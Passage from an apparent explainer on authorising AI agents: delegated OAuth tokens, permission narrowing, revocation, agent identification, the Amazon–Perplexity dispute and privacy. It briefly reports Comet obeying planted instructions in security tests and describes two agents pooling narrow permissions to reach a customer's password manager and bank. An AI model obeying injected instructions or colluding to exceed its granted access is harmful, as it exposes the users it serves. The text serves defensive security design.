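The outermost actor is the one now using the token, and the innermost is the earliest. The shop can read the whole history, but it must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's other main claims. If the shop distrusts the travel agent, it therefore can't use the nested claim to refuse a request that came through that agent. The authorisation server would have to stop the exchange before the token reached the shop. The Coalition for Secure AI's advice doesn't fit well with this restriction on the shop, because its worked example has each service enforce a limit on the length of the chain.

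The usual safeguard is to give each agent no more than the one before it had. If S₀ is the set of things the customer may do and Sₙ is what the nth agent may do, then:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

There are two ways to enforce this. In the first, each agent asks a central server for a narrower token to pass on. The server can refuse, and it can cancel tokens later, but every step takes time. In the second, an agent narrows the token itself without contacting anyone, using formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits. This is quicker and works between organisations that share no server, but it makes cancellation harder, which South already calls a "largely unsolved" problem. If the customer dismisses her personal assistant, there is no sure way to tell a payment agent three steps away that its token is no longer valid. South suggests limiting how many times each token can be used, to reduce the harm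 if cancellation comes late.

Parecki and colleagues take a centralized approach. A program can't reuse one service's grant at another service. Each time it moves to another service, it needs a new grant from an identity provider that the new service trusts.

Narrowing permissions along one chain doesn't stop two agents that got theirs separately from combining them. The coalition warns that agents can together do something that neither could do alone. In the earlier example, an agent needed both the customer's mail and her texts to get into her password manager and her bank. If one agent could read only her mail and another only her texts, they could get in by sharing what they read. Both tokens would be narrow and correctly named, and neither service would have broken a rule by accepting them. Whoever decides what each agent may do should therefore consider which other agents it talks to.

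### Extending OAuth or building something new

Kasselman and colleagues think that much of the work on agent identity repeats what older standards do, and that separately designed systems will be incompatible. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise warns organisations against building a second login system just for agents. Another individual draft, the IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, also combines existing OAuth extensions, including ones for recording a user's consent and passing authority along a chain.

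South also wants to keep OAuth, but points to more things it can't yet do. OAuth assumes one user granting access to one program, which doesn't fit an agent that serves a team or finds a new service in the middle of a task. He discusses newer designs, such as portable identities that an agent controls with its own keys. Another design, KYAPay, combines verified identity and payment details in one token, so that an agent can sign up for a service it has never used.

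The two sides partly agree. Even Kasselman and colleagues accept that getting a user's approval in the middle of a task may need further design work, because under CIBA only the program that wants access can start a request. Many of the people involved work for companies that sell login systems and would benefit from a solution that extends them. But for account security, the case for extending existing standards seems stronger. Services already run OAuth servers, know how to cancel tokens and have years of experience with how attackers abuse them. With a new system, services would have to learn this again, and agents would keep using cookies and passwords until most services adopted it.

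### Shutting out rivals

A shop that can recognise agents by a claim in the token can also use that claim to refuse to serve them. It might protect its customers by stopping all agents from changing recovery addresses, but it might also block a competitor's agent from comparing prices in order to protect its own profits.

In a lawsuit filed against Perplexity in November 2025, Amazon objected that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permission and needs no separate permission from the shop. Both arguments have some force. Amazon can't apply security rules to agents it can't identify, but if Comet has to identify itself, Amazon can use that information to block a rival to its own shopping tools.

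A shop may also have genuine security reasons to block one company's agent. Comet, for instance, obeyed planted instructions in tests by Brave and Zenity. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a shop is worried about security or competition. Rules that restrict an action regardless of who made the agent, such as a ban on all agents changing passwords, would be easier to defend.

South worries that as sites block more automated visitors to stop abuse, they may also lock out well-behaved agents that people have asked to do something useful. He sees promise in Web Bot Auth, a proposal for agents to sign their web requests so that sites can recognise them, but notes that it could divide the web into a part for trusted agents and a more restricted part for anonymous ones. The coalition describes two models for deciding which agents to trust. In one, a registry lists approved agents, as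 in a scheme run by the payments company Visa. In the other, each site checks a visiting agent's signed credentials and applies its own policy. A registry gives a shop more certainty, but a small developer has to persuade the registry's operator to list its agent before any shop will accept it.

### What identification costs in privacy

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the services it visits can combine their records. A pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site could discover that they share a customer, even if she gave each a different email address. South acknowledges this conflict between accountability and privacy, and suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as having permission to read a medical record, without revealing its identity. These methods are hard to combine with existing login standards.

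Kasselman and colleagues say services must keep durable logs that include the agent, the user, the action and the decision, but should put as little personal information in tokens as possible. One way is to issue tokens that are meaningless strings to anyone who steals them, and have the service look up what each one allows through the authorisation server. A simpler measure against tracking would be to give the agent a different identifier at each service. Each service could still recognise and block the agent, and the agent's maker could trace it if someone complained, but a pharmacy and a bookshop, for example, would have no shared identifier to compare.

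Even with this, a central identity provider would see the agent's activity. Parecki and colleagues point out that when two applications connect through ordinary OAuth, the user's identity provider doesn't see the connection. Their grant routes the request through that provider. An employer will usually want this visibility, because it can then find and stop an agent that has connected to the wrong service. A private user whose mail company is also her identity provider might not want the company to have a list of every service her agent uses.
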